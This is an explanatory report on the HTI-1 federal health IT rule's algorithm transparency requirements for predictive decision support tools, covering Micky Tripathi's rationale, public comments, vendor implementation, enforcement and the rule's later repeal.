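# Micky Tripathi's HTI-1 algorithm transparency requirements: reception, implementation and repeal

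## What did HTI-1 require, and why did Tripathi want it?

HTI-1 is a US federal rule on health record software. Among many other provisions, it required vendors of certified products to disclose how the predictive algorithms they supply with those products are built, tested and maintained. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalized the rule in December 2023 and published it on January 9, 2024. Its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which coordinates federal policy on electronic health records, wrote the rule. A later ONC rule, HTI-5, removes the algorithm requirements in late December 2026.

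ONC's certification program for health record software is voluntary. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), the final rule, traces ONC's powers to run it to the HITECH Act of 2009. But Medicare payment policy refers to a "Base EHR", a defined set of core functions for record systems, and ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) set out a plan to add the new requirements to that definition. The final rule did so and gave vendors until December 31, 2024 to comply. Conditions of certification affect most of American medicine because more than 96% of the country's hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, according to the HHS release reprinted in Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

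Micky Tripathi became National Coordinator, the head of ONC, in January 2021. In *Statement of Micky Tripathi*, Tripathi (2023) told a House committee that he had spent more than 20 years in the health technology industry, working on data exchange and analytics, and that the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, had also asked him to help coordinate the department's work on AI. He has since moved to a buyer of health technology, the Mayo Clinic, where The Conference Board's *Micky Tripathi* lists him as chief AI implementation officer.

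### Which tools the rule covered

The algorithm requirements are in one certification criterion, for "decision support interventions" (DSIs). A DSI is a software function, such as an alert or a risk score, that helps clinicians make decisions. ONC distinguishes evidence-based DSIs, which apply rules that people wrote, from predictive DSIs, which use a model that learned relationships from training data.

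In its resource guide to the criterion, ONC (2024) classifies models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, readmission or suicide as predictive. A large language model that drafts clinical notes would likely count too, and so would a model that routes patients' messages by learning who answered similar ones before. Body mass index would not count, because its formula was not derived from training data, and neither would the SOFA index, a scale of organ failure that experts devised by consensus. The definition has no risk threshold, and it covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones if they affect certified functions.

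A vendor had to disclose information about a predictive DSI only if it supplied the tool as part of its certified product. ONC's *Decision support interventions* interprets this to cover any tool that the vendor has explicitly offered its customers the capability to use, whoever developed it. If a hospital built its own model, or bought one separately from a technology company, the record vendor owed no information about it, even when the predictions appeared on the vendor's screens. The vendor only had to provide fields where the hospital could record that information itself. A vendor could also certify its product without supplying any predictive tool.

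### The 31 source attributes

For each predictive DSI, certified software had to support 31 "source attributes", items of information about the tool. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), arranges them in nine groups.

| Group | Items | What they cover | Could the vendor mark them unavailable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer's name and contact details; funding source; meaning of the output value; type of output | No |
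| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces clinical management | No |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Tasks, situations or populations to avoid; known risks and limitations | No |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Criteria for including patients in the training data; use of race, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and similar variables; demographic representativeness; relevance to the intended setting | No |
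| Fairness process | 2 | Approach to making the output fair; methods for managing bias | No |
| External validation | 4 | Where testing took place outside the original data source; who did it; which patients it covered; how it worked | Yes, all four |
| Measured performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in data from the training source; validity and fairness in outside data; studies of patient outcomes | Only the two results from outside data and the outcome studies |
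| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | Process and frequency of monitoring for validity and for fairness; validity and fairness in local data | Only the two local results |
| Updates | 2 | Process and frequency of updates; frequency of corrections to performance | Yes, both |

A vendor had to complete 20 of the items for the tools it supplied and could mark the other 11 as unavailable. ONC made a further allowance for models taken from published research, where the vendor may be unable to access the training data or reconstruct the missing facts.

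The software had to show these descriptions, in plain language, to "a limited set of identified users" whom the customer chose. This was narrower than ONC's original proposal. A hospital might choose its AI governance committee or every doctor. The same users could edit the entries, record the results of local tests, and add attributes the regulation did not list.

### Risk management and upkeep

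The second set of duties, called intervention risk management, required a vendor to analyze each predictive DSI it supplied for risks in eight areas: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. The vendor then had to mitigate the risks it found and govern the tool through policies and controls, including controls on how it acquired, managed and used data. ONC prescribed no particular framework and let vendors apply more rigor to some tools than to others.

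The vendor also had to publish a general summary of these risk management practices at a link anyone could open without preconditions. The summary did not have to reveal code, model tuning or parameter choices, which vendors regard as trade secrets. The 31 attributes of a given tool went to customers rather than the public.

From January 1, 2025, vendors had to review the attributes and the risk management information and update them as necessary. For example, if a vendor knew that a customer had tested a model for fairness after installation, it had to add the result.

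Under these provisions, ONC did not approve models, set a minimum level of performance, or specify which measures of validity or fairness vendors should report. A vendor could disclose that its model performed badly and still hold a certificate. Checking was also light, since vendors attested to a certification body that they conformed and, according to the May 2024 guide, the criterion had no test procedure.

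### What a hospital would learn about a sepsis score

Software that predicts sepsis shows what the attributes were for. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that scores every patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic Systems, a major vendor of health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its accuracy varied widely in independent tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier external validations found an area under the curve (AUC) ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

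*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gave the most detailed comparison, running Epic's first model alongside its 2022 successor on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The first model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 7 to 14 of every 100 encounters it flagged involved sepsis. The second model did better in every system, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and 13 to 26 true cases per 100 flagged.

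Suppose a hospital had been offered such a score with all 31 fields complete. The entry on output would explain what the number means. A score of 60 on Epic's second model, for example, does not mean a 60% risk, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The entries on development would describe the patients in the training data and how relevant they are to the hospital's own patients. For the second model, these entries would also need to cover local training, since Epic developed it on three health systems and each customer then trains it on its own records. The hospital might find, under known limitations, that scores in the first hour are unreliable for patients who have no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and discarded those scores, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis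 cases at each site.

The validation fields would let the hospital compare the developer's own results with those of outsiders. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second model at three internal sites. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company as the source of that figure. Differences between sites matter as much as the average, because a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alarms. To catch 60% of cases, the threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory.

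To assess fairness, the hospital would look for results by group. Using one common definition of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues found AUCs at Mass General Brigham of 0.92 for Black patients, 0.88 for White patients, 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men. The monitoring fields would show how often somebody rechecks the model's validity and fairness. Dutta and colleagues calculated overall performance weekly for about five months and detected no drift.

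The example has two weaknesses. The first Epic model's problems would have shown up in the fields for external validation and local performance, which are among the 11 that a vendor could mark unavailable. Disclosure also might not have exposed the causes. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues think may have contributed to its poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects infection already, so a warning that depends on the order comes late. The regulation required vendors to disclose demographic and social inputs, but none of the 31 items specifically called for a list of clinical inputs.

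The freedom to choose measures also means that two vendors could fill in the same field honestly and still give a hospital numbers it cannot compare. Dutta and colleagues, for example, obtained an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 on the same patients, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied.

### Tripathi's case for disclosure

Tripathi came to the subject through health equity. When an interviewer asked about biased algorithms in April 2021, he told HIStalk (2021), a health technology news site, that ONC was "just at the beginning" of thinking about the issue. At ONC's annual meeting on December 15, 2023, in a conversation recorded by the health policy podcast Tradeoffs, he said the work began in earnest in the summer of 2021, after the health secretary asked what equity problems health technology raised.

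His main example there was a scheduling algorithm that a provider in California had used to predict which patients would miss their appointments. The provider double- or triple-booked those patients' slots. Patients with unreliable transport were more likely to get a high score, so they faced long waits when they did arrive, and some might lose a job over it. The provider stopped once it understood the effect. The case helps explain why a rule on clinical software also covered scheduling tools, because the tool looked harmless and nobody had intended harm.

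In his written testimony to the House committee two days earlier, Tripathi argued more broadly that even a well-designed model can fail where patients differ from those in its training data, or as data and clinical habits change over time. He wrote that buyers cannot see this because they lack information about what goes into a model and how it performs. On stage he borrowed a joke from John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic about fantastic algorithms developed on "a million blond Lutherans" in Minnesota. He said such a model might work perfectly well in Puerto Rico, but users there ought to know where it came from.

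Tripathi told the audience that his remedy, the nine categories, was something "you can think of as a nutrition label", though he allowed that the analogy was open to debate. Kathryn Marchesini, ONC's chief privacy officer, had already used the phrase about the proposal, as quoted in ONC's *AI in medicine needs to be carefully deployed to counter bias*. Tripathi expected the label to work through the market. A provider comparing two products would see that one had all its fields filled in while the other was "pretty spotty", which would give developers a reason to do better. The decision would stay with the buyer, and he said ONC was "not approving these in the way that FDA approves medical devices".

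He defended the lack of fixed fairness measures on similar grounds. The industry had not agreed on the best ones, and ONC would have been "precisely wrong" if it had tried to prescribe them in 2023. He thought good standards emerge when people use competing methods until only a few remain in use, and government can then ask everyone to settle on one. This solves the comparability problem only in the long run, and only if hospitals read the labels and press vendors about them.

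Tripathi also presented the rule as a way to increase the use of AI in medicine. He told the House committee that doctors' worries about a "black box" were holding back adoption, according to Targeted Oncology's *Seizing the Promise and Managing the Risks of AI*. In MedCity News' *ONC Chief* (2024), he predicted that the rule would "spur more adoption" and might improve the quality of the tools on sale. He called himself and his colleagues "big AI optimists" in Healthcare Dive's *ONC’s Micky Tripathi on laying the digital floor for healthcare AI*, but warned that adoption without "rules of the road" would cause inadvertent and perhaps malicious harm.

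ONC gave the same reasoning in its own documents. It wanted disclosure to let users judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe (FAVES). It also explained the risk management duties, the part of the rule that fits the nutrition label comparison least well. *Increasing the Transparency and Trustworthiness of AI in Health Care* (2023), an ONC blog post on the proposal, draws on the history of predictive models in financial services, where information about how firms had developed and validated their models had not been enough to prevent harm. ONC concluded that users also needed to know whether the organization behind a model was competent to manage it.

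## What did critics and supporters say in 2023, and how did ONC reply?

ONC published its HTI-1 proposal on April 18, 2023 and took comments until June 20. The proposed algorithm requirements were much broader than the final ones. Vendors would have had to provide information about every predictive DSI that their certified products, in ONC's words, "enable or interface with". A product would enable a tool if the tool's calculations ran inside the product, even if a hospital or an outside company had written the tool. It would interface with a tool that ran elsewhere if it launched the tool or showed users the results. Each vendor would have had to attest whether its product did either, and vendors that answered "yes" would have had to meet the requirements on source attributes and risk management.

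Lawyers quickly noted the proposal's breadth. Akin Gump's *ONC Proposes Sweeping Health IT Certification Program Requirements for Predictive Decision Support* (2023) noted that it covered financial and administrative algorithms as well as clinical ones. The National Law Review (2023) added that it applied regardless of a tool's risk or developer. ONC had certified simpler decision support since 2010, but Steven Lane told the first meeting of an advisory task force that predictive models were "really a new domain" for its rules (ONC, *HTI-1 Proposed Rule Task Force 2023 Meeting Transcript*, 2023).

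ONC answered the comments in the preamble to the final rule, where it described commenters as "largely supportive" of the decision support proposals but divided on the details, with a minority opposed to the new criterion altogether. It did not name or count the commenters, so the preamble shows the arguments more clearly than how many organizations made each one.

| Subject | Proposal, April 2023 | Final rule, January 2024 |
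|---|---|---|
| Tools for which the vendor owes information | Any predictive DSI the product enables or interfaces with | Only those the vendor supplies as part of the product |
| Attestation | "Yes" or "no" on predictive DSIs | Dropped |
| Definition of a predictive DSI | Any purpose, risk level or developer | Wording tightened, breadth kept |
| Access to source attributes | Users, by direct display, drill-down or link | A limited set of identified users, by any method |
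| Electronic feedback from users | All decision support | Evidence-based tools only |
| Risk management | Practices, detailed documentation, annual review and a public summary | Practices, review as necessary and a public summary |
| Minimum performance or fairness | None | None |
| Deadline | End of 2024 | End of 2024 |

### Burden on record vendors

The EHR Association, the trade group of electronic health record vendors, objected that ONC was regulating the wrong companies. Its chair, David Bucciferro (2023), wrote in *The Undue Burden of ONC’s HTI-1 On Providers, HIT Developers* that transparency duties should fall on those who create decision alerts, because record systems mainly deliver them. Many vendors get their decision support content from the same suppliers, so each would have to repeat the same work. Hospitals also write many alerts themselves, and vendors don't control their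 content.

Two members of the association's executive committee expanded on the argument in an interview with Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, the week after comments closed. Hans Buitendijk of Oracle accepted that users needed transparency about AI but wanted "more onus on the originators". Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health said HHS was using ONC to pursue what looked like a priority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. She said people could see this as "a misapplication of certification authority".

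ONC conceded that vendors would be responsible only for the tools they supply, not for those that hospitals write or buy for themselves. It also promised that a customer's decisions would not affect a vendor's compliance. But it did not shift the duty to describe a tool to the tool's originator. A vendor that includes another company's model in its product takes on "stewardship and accountability" for it, and ONC expected the vendor to have the business relationship it needed to get the information. Some duplication remained, because two vendors that both supplied LACE+, a published model that predicts readmission, would each have to describe it.

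The final rule was narrower in scope, but it gave some vendors a new task. Under the proposal, a vendor that attested "no" would not have had to build the fields for predictive tools. The final rule required every vendor seeking the certificate to build them, even if it supplied no predictive tool, so that its customers could describe the models they had written or bought. ONC thought this would take little more work than building the fields for evidence-based tools.

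ONC rejected the suggestion that the work belonged to the FDA. It replied that the two agencies had separate powers and purposes, and that it had consulted the FDA on the definition. It also refused to exempt tools that the FDA had authorized, since their manufacturers would already have much of the required information. ONC's argument was stronger on coverage, because the FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which a model for scheduling appointments probably does not.

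As a fallback, the association asked ONC to limit the rule to interruptive alerts created by the vendor. An interruptive alert stops clinicians until they respond, while a passive one, such as a sepsis score shown on a patient list, does not. ONC accepted much of the vendor limit through the "supplied by" test but refused to exclude passive alerts, so the sepsis score stayed within the rule.

Commenters also discussed interruptive alerts in response to ONC's proposal on user feedback. ONC had proposed that clinicians be able to respond electronically to decision support, and that hospitals be able to export the responses along with the action each clinician took. Some commenters feared that recording the action would reduce decision support to simple yes-or-no designs, and Bucciferro pointed out that a passive alert has no user action to record. ONC dropped the feature for predictive tools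 but kept it for evidence-based ones. It noted that it had proposed a similar feature in 2015, when many commenters said existing systems already had it. Later research found that the feature was not widely available.

### The deadline

Burchell called the timelines across the whole rule the association's "No. 1" concern. She told Healthcare Innovation that the proposal had spent a long time at ONC and the White House budget office, but the government had not moved the industry's deadlines to match. Vendors also needed time between certifying a product and the date hospitals had to use it, and they could not control when customers installed an upgrade. Bucciferro called the end-of-2024 deadline for the algorithm requirements "unrealistic". Other commenters suggested putting predictive tools in a separate criterion with a longer timetable.

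ONC refused to move the date or split the criterion. It argued that many of the required functions resembled ones that certified products already had, that it had cut the scope, and that the technology was changing too fast to wait. It did extend the timetable for nearly every other standard and criterion in the rule, which it said would free vendors to concentrate on decision support. For example, it required the third version of the government's core set of health data from January 1, 2026, which matched the association's request for a deadline at the end of 2025.

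This addressed the complaint about total workload better than the complaint about the algorithm requirements. HHS released the final text in December 2023, so vendors had about a year to build the fields, gather information about each model and set up risk management.

### A broad definition

Many commenters found the definition of a predictive DSI too broad or too vague. Some wanted ONC to add the word "clinical", which would have excluded administrative tools. Others wanted to limit the rule to high-risk tools, or to exclude laboratory tests, consumer devices or tools that hospitals develop for themselves. Vendors worried about borderline cases, such as suggested word completions, default selections and improvements that software learns from its users' behavior.

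ONC changed the wording slightly and refused every requested exclusion. It cut "or example" from "training or example data" and replaced "intended to support decision-making" with "supports decision-making". It acknowledged that the result was "not markedly different". It also admitted that the proposal had "imperfectly placed" a passage listing order sets, patient lists and reminder messages as kinds of intervention. These items count as predictive only if they rely on a model that learned from training data.

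The examples ONC added to the preamble probably helped vendors more than the new wording. A model that highlights the order a doctor is most likely to select would count as predictive. A children's growth chart would not, because it describes the distribution of one variable, such as weight, rather than predicting it from others. Text recognition that only makes a scanned document searchable would not count either, because it doesn't support a decision. But ONC hedged each example with "likely" and said the answer would depend on the facts about each technology, so vendors still had to classify their own products.

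ONC also said it left out unsupervised learning, in which a model is trained to find patterns in data without known outcomes, because nobody could fill in the fields on accuracy and fairness. A program that groups similar patients, for example, has no correct answer to compare with its output. Large language models are different because they are trained to predict the next word, which can be checked against the text.

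ONC argued that ranking tools by risk would be complicated, since some affect the care of millions of people only indirectly. It cited research on scheduling models like the one in Tripathi's example of double-booked patients. Such indirect effects are a good reason to cover administrative tools, but they do not show that every tool needs the same 31 fields. The rule required the same fields for a model that suggests billing codes as for one that predicts sepsis. ONC defended this, saying that medical coders would benefit from information about the codes a model suggests.

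Some commenters also said the definition could cover companies that make general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and that regulators should judge these systems by specific use. ONC agreed that specific uses should be judged but would not exclude language models. It did not accept that they are complete "black-boxes" about which nobody can tell users anything useful. The "supplied by" test largely met AI developers' concern, because the duty fell on a record vendor that built a language model into its product. The vendor would still need information from the model's developer to complete the fields.

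### Tools made by third parties

Vendors' strongest objection was to the phrase "enables or interfaces with". Certified products must let outside apps connect through standard interfaces, and a vendor may have no contract with the apps' developers. Commenters said vendors often would not know which apps contained predictive models and could not make the developers describe them. A vendor might truthfully attest "no", and one hospital might then connect its own model months later. Vendors would therefore have felt obliged to attest "yes" from the start, which would have made the choice pointless.

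ONC accepted this reasoning and dropped both the attestation and the phrase. Some commenters had suggested that the duties should apply where a contract specifically covers the use of a tool, and ONC used that example to explain what "supplied by" means. It also treated a vendor's subsidiary as the vendor, so that a vendor could not avoid the duties by supplying a tool through a subsidiary. If a laboratory uses a predictive model to produce a test result and sends the result to the hospital's record system, the record system's vendor has no duties for that model.

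The advisory task force had leaned toward the opposite view. In its report to ONC's Health Information Technology Advisory Committee (HITAC), *Recommendations on the Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023), it also asked ONC to clarify the two terms. But it saw no difference in what a vendor would have to do under each, and thought the transparency requirements applied to any decision support tool that a certified product called on.

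ONC's change removed an obligation that vendors could not reliably meet, but also the only provision that would have produced information about tools hospitals bought elsewhere. ONC acknowledged the need for such information when commenters asked it to exclude hospitals' own tools from the definition. It replied that clinicians may use a model built by their own health system without knowing how it was developed or tested. The final rule gave hospitals empty fields for this information and let them decide whether to fill them in.

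### Legal authority

Some opponents argued that ONC had no power to impose these requirements. They pointed to the part of the law that lists conditions of certification and asked ONC to show where each change fitted. They also objected to rules that would affect uncertified software if it connected to a certified product.

ONC replied that its power to set certification criteria comes from other provisions, and that the list, which Congress added in 2016, had expanded the program rather than limited it. Congress had defined a qualified electronic health record as one with the capacity to "provide clinical decision support", without setting specific limits on that capacity. ONC argued that Congress expected the criteria to change with the technology. The narrower scope weakened the objection about uncertified software, since the final requirements applied to vendors that had chosen to seek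 certification, but it left open whether requirements on risk management and fairness belong in a certification program.

### Liability, trade secrets and privacy

The fear of legal exposure was more about clinicians and hospitals than vendors. Commenters told ONC that plain-language descriptions of a model could create "legal liability and vulnerability" for them, and stressed that the information had to be useful and understandable. Presumably, the worry was that if a label warned that a model performed poorly for some group of patients, and a doctor relied on the model for such a patient, a lawyer could ask why the doctor ignored the warning.

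ONC said liability was outside the scope of the rule. Elsewhere in the preamble, it noted that nothing required users to read the source attributes, but added that some users might already have duties under anti-discrimination laws. Neither remark explains how a court would treat a doctor who had not read a warning, so ONC left this objection largely unanswered.

ONC had tried to answer the trade secret objection in advance, writing in the proposal that the source attributes would not require anyone to disclose intellectual property. Because outside developers might not want a record vendor to see details of their models, the proposal also said vendors could let them enter their information in a way that kept it hidden from the vendor. ONC repeated this in the final rule but did not require vendors to offer it.

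Other opponents said the source attributes were too prescriptive, would stifle competition and could compromise patients' privacy. They asked how detailed the descriptions had to be and wanted limits on what became public. ONC disagreed. It had reviewed 17 sets of reporting guidelines from industry and academia to choose the attributes, favoring the ones that appeared most often and that users could interpret. The decision to show the attributes only to selected users also eased the concern about making them public.

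### Calls for stronger rules

Several commenters thought the proposal was too weak. They said it would not ensure that developers designed tools with equity in mind, validated them for all patient populations or were accountable for the results. One objected that ONC did not require equity testing across groups of patients. ONC pointed to the fields on validity and fairness but would not require a minimum result. In the proposal, it had called specific measures or thresholds "premature" because there was no agreement on them. Tripathi gave the same defense in person that December. The lack of agreement explains why ONC set no threshold, but it is a less convincing reason not to require any testing on outside data, since ONC could have required a test and left the choice of measure open.

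Supporters of disclosure won one addition, the continuing duty to review and update the attributes. ONC added it in response to concerns in the comments about whether the information vendors provided would be accurate, relevant and timely.

Commenters disagreed about where users should see the information. Some valued it at the point of care, where it could help a clinician judge whether to trust an output. Others warned that crowded screens would make software harder to use, and one said most of the information would matter when a hospital was choosing a product. ONC stopped prescribing how software should display the attributes and let hospitals restrict access to a few people. It still maintained that the attributes would help an individual user see whether a tool works well for a patient "like theirs", although users can see them only if their hospital gives them access.

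The most ambitious ideas for patients came from the task force. It heard from Grace Cordovano of Enlightening Results, who presented the perspective of patients and their care partners on May 3, and its members included patients, clinicians and vendors. HITAC's task force recommended that ONC:

- require developers to publish each tool's attributes on a searchable web page with no login
- work with the FDA on a patient-friendly "nutrition label" and require it wherever patients use such tools
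- involve patients and clinicians in choosing a tool's inputs and outputs
- let both groups report risks to people whom the training data may have missed, such as those with rare diseases
- make software warn users when important data are missing or when a patient's record shows that the tool is unsuitable
- keep large language models out of certified products unless their developers could clearly explain the data sources and logic behind the outputs

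ONC adopted none of these six as requirements. Other commenters had also asked for a standard format for the attributes, partly because doctors who change employers would otherwise have to learn a new layout each time. ONC declined to set one. It said no consensus format existed and invited industry, academics and patient groups to develop one. ONC had named patients among the users whom transparency would help, but the final rule gave them no right to see a tool's attributes.

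## Were the requirements carried out, and was the information used?

The algorithm requirements took effect on schedule at the start of 2025, and vendors built software to meet them. There is much less evidence on whether the fields held useful information, and almost none on whether hospital staff read them. A vendor could comply by supplying vague entries, even if nobody opened them, so evidence of compliance does not show that the information was useful or that staff read it.

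### How a vendor got certified

HTI-1 took effect on March 11, 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* web page. Vendors with products certified to ONC's older criterion for decision support had until December 31 to update them and deliver the updates to customers. The older criterion expired the next day, and from then on only the new one counted toward the Base EHR definition. A vendor that missed the deadline could therefore put its customers' standing in Medicare programs at risk.

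ONC's May 2024 guide for developers sets out the process. A vendor had to:

1. Build the functions. Users had to be able to activate predictive tools from any source and to open and edit the fields, 31 for each predictive tool and 13 for each evidence-based one.
2. Check the new screens for usability and test those that its earlier certification had not covered.
3. Complete the attributes, carry out the risk management and write the public summary, if it supplied any predictive tools.
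4. Send a link to the summary to a certification body, an organization that ONC authorizes to issue certificates, and attest that the product conformed.

The certification body had to review the summary before issuing the certificate and then post it on ONC's public list of certified products. But ONC let vendors decide how much detail to give, so a reviewer had little basis for rejecting a thin summary.

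### Vendors' complaints and ONC's guidance

The EHR Association acknowledged that ONC had narrowed the rule but still thought the deadline was too short. In *Concerns and Uncertainty In the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule*, Jamison (2024), chair of the association's executive committee, called the 12-month timetable "a formidable challenge". Much of the work she listed concerned rule-based alerts rather than AI. Vendors had to write nine new source attributes for every evidence-based tool they supplied, and build features that let clinicians comment on alerts and hospitals export the comments.

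Medicare's rules made the timetable tighter because the agency that runs Medicare had said it would hold hospitals and doctors to the same dates as vendors. Most hospitals and doctors prefer one major upgrade a year, and vendors often need to release new functions at least a year before customers must use them. Jamison asked ONC not to enforce the requirements for six to 12 months. ONC does not appear to have agreed. In December 2024 it was still telling clinicians that the requirements would start on January 1, and Healthcare Dive (2025) reported that they had taken effect at the start of the year.

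Jamison also complained that vendors had no guide to the new criterion. This was at least partly out of date, because a copy of ONC's companion guide is dated March 11, four weeks before her article. The fuller developer guide came in May, when vendors had about seven months left to comply. In July, ONC summarized the rules in a short explainer, *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), and in October it announced another session of its "roadshow" for developers.

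The May guide settled some practical questions. For example, order sets, icons and clinical calculators might need the comment function if clinicians saw them during care, while rules running in the background did not. Two of ONC's other clarifications made compliance easier but may have made the disclosures less informative:

- If a language model took only free text as input, the vendor could state that its training data did not include variables such as race or language. That may be true of the data's formal fields, but clinical notes often mention both, so the entry could mislead a reader.
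- A vendor did not have to review the risk management information of other companies. It still had to analyze the risks of any outside model it supplied, but it could do so without seeing the original developer's analysis.

In December 2024, ONC added privacy and security requirements for certified decision support that it said it had mistakenly left out of HTI-1 (Healthcare IT News, *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*). It gave vendors until the end of 2027 to meet them.

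That same month, ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024) advised clinicians, the intended users of the information, to tell their managers and vendors, "show me the source attributes!" It warned them that their employer decided who got access. ONC called reading the entries best practice, since a tool with discriminatory results could violate civil rights law. It also advised clinicians to treat a field marked unknown as evidence about the tool's quality.

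The leaflet also described two ways the information could reach more people than HTI-1 required. Vendors could not stop customers from discussing or publishing the attributes. HTI-1 gave patients no right to see them, but ONC thought that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally gave them that right when a predictive tool had contributed to a decision about their care. Patients would presumably have to know about the tool before they could ask.

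### What vendors delivered

The number of products certified to the DSI criterion is uncertain. ONC's HTI-5 proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), counts 707 active certifications of all kinds in June 2025. It also counts the products certified to three little-used criteria (35, 36 and 54), but its discussion of the DSI criterion gives no count. The number was probably large, because the Base EHR definition included the criterion. It would have been below 707, because vendors can certify products for a narrower set of functions.

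A few vendors' public pages show what they built. Sevocity put the attributes in a tool for clinic administrators, with tabs for the model's purpose, patient population, development and fairness. Only customers with an active predictive tool can use it, according to Sevocity's help page *Predictive DSI*. Developers who register an app on Health Samurai's platform can declare that the app is a DSI and then enter the attributes themselves, according to the company's *source attributes* page. This puts the work on the tools' creators, as the EHR Association wanted in 2023.

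EHRYourWay went beyond the minimum by publishing its source attributes along with its risk management practices in its *170.315(b)(11) Decision Support Interventions Disclosure*. The document also covers how customers can configure the tools and comment on them. The company's evidence-based tools include drug interaction and allergy alerts.

These examples show that some vendors built the fields and published disclosures, but three vendors are too few to represent the market. Nobody appears to have published a systematic review of the risk management summaries, although they are public. The attributes are harder to study because they are inside customers' software, so nobody has measured how complete or useful they were.

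HTI-1 still allowed much information to stay out of public view. For example, it did not require Epic to publish the variables and weights behind the Epic Health Composite Score. These are not public, according to *Integrating quantitative biometrics and automated risk stratification for ophthalmic surgical triage*, a paper on planning eye surgery.

### Enforcement

ONC does not appear to have suspended the source attribute or risk management requirements before it moved to repeal them. ONC's *Enforcement Discretion Notices* (2025) say that it would temporarily not enforce various other rules, and some of these affected the DSI criterion indirectly. *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* (2026), by the certification company Drummond Group, describes another notice from April 2025.

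| Date in 2025 | What ONC relaxed | Effect on the algorithm requirements |
|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Support for data on sexual orientation and gender identity | Affected two of the demographic variables in the core data set that the criterion uses |
| April | Reporting on six of seven measures of how customers use certified software | None |
| June 30 | Plans and most results for testing products in real settings | Vendors no longer had to report results for decision support |
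| July 31 | Technical standards for reporting cases of disease to public health agencies | None |
| November 24 | Software updates due on January 1, 2026 | Two more months to support newer data elements |
| November 24 | Vendors' twice-yearly attestation, due by October 31 | Two more months to attest to a set of conditions that includes keeping attributes up to date |

Both November notices followed a government shutdown that had closed ONC's website and testing tools for six weeks. ONC's *Certification Criteria Compliance Dates Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025) included the DSI criterion but covered only the updates due in January 2026, so vendors still had to meet the duties that had applied since the start of 2025.

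The June notice probably did the most to limit what outsiders could learn. Federal law requires vendors to test how certified products exchange data in real settings, and ONC had required an annual public report. In the HTI-5 proposal, ONC used the reports for 2024 to show that clinicians relied on a different function. Epic's customers, for example, had reconciled 66 million medications from outside records with their own.

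Products certified to the DSI criterion first reached customers in early 2025, so reports on that year's tests would have been due in March 2026. ONC waived the reports for every criterion except those on data interfaces. Six months after the waiver, ONC wrote in the Federal Register that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. The waived reports might not have shown whether anyone had, since the tests concern data exchange, but they were one of the few routine ways evidence of use could have become public.

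Certification bodies could also check products after issuing a certificate. SLI Compliance's *ONC New*, a notice from one of these bodies, relays a request from ONC to check whether users could see the source attributes of evidence-based tools. That request concerned the older criterion, which had its own shorter list of attributes and expired at the end of 2024. There seem to be no published results of similar checks on predictive tools, and no published case of ONC or a certification body penalizing a vendor over them. This could mean that vendors complied or that nobody looked closely, since attestations and certificates show only that vendors declared their compliance.

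### Did hospitals use the information?

The closest evidence comes from surveys of how hospitals evaluate predictive models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports several. In one, 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. In another, of hospitals that had adopted the technology, 70.7% assessed accuracy and 56.9% assessed bias. A third found that only 44% of hospitals assessed bias locally, although they used models from their record vendor.

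The surveys covered different groups of hospitals, so the figures cannot show whether evaluation improved once the attributes became available. They do suggest a problem for Tripathi's theory that informed buyers would push vendors to improve. A hospital that did no bias testing of its own had no result to enter in the field for fairness in local data, but it also had the most to gain from whatever the vendor disclosed.

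None of these percentages measures use of the attributes, since a hospital can test a model without reading the vendor's description, or read the description without testing the model. In a survey cited in the same review, 73.1% of clinicians named bias or a lack of trust or transparency as a critical barrier to using AI. That does not show that they viewed the attributes, particularly if their employers had not granted them access. Vendors could probably use their usage logs to count how many people did, but none appears to have published such figures.

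There is weak evidence that some hospitals used the attributes when buying software. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook for academic medical centers, requires them on its checklist for new clinical AI tools. It also credits the rule with leading several major centers to adopt model cards. But the handbook wrongly tells hospitals that they must supply all 31 attributes for models they build themselves. If centers followed that advice, HTI-1 may have produced some documentation that it did not legally require. A count of clinicians opening the attributes could easily miss their use by purchasing committees, which might read them once, before anyone used the tool on a patient.

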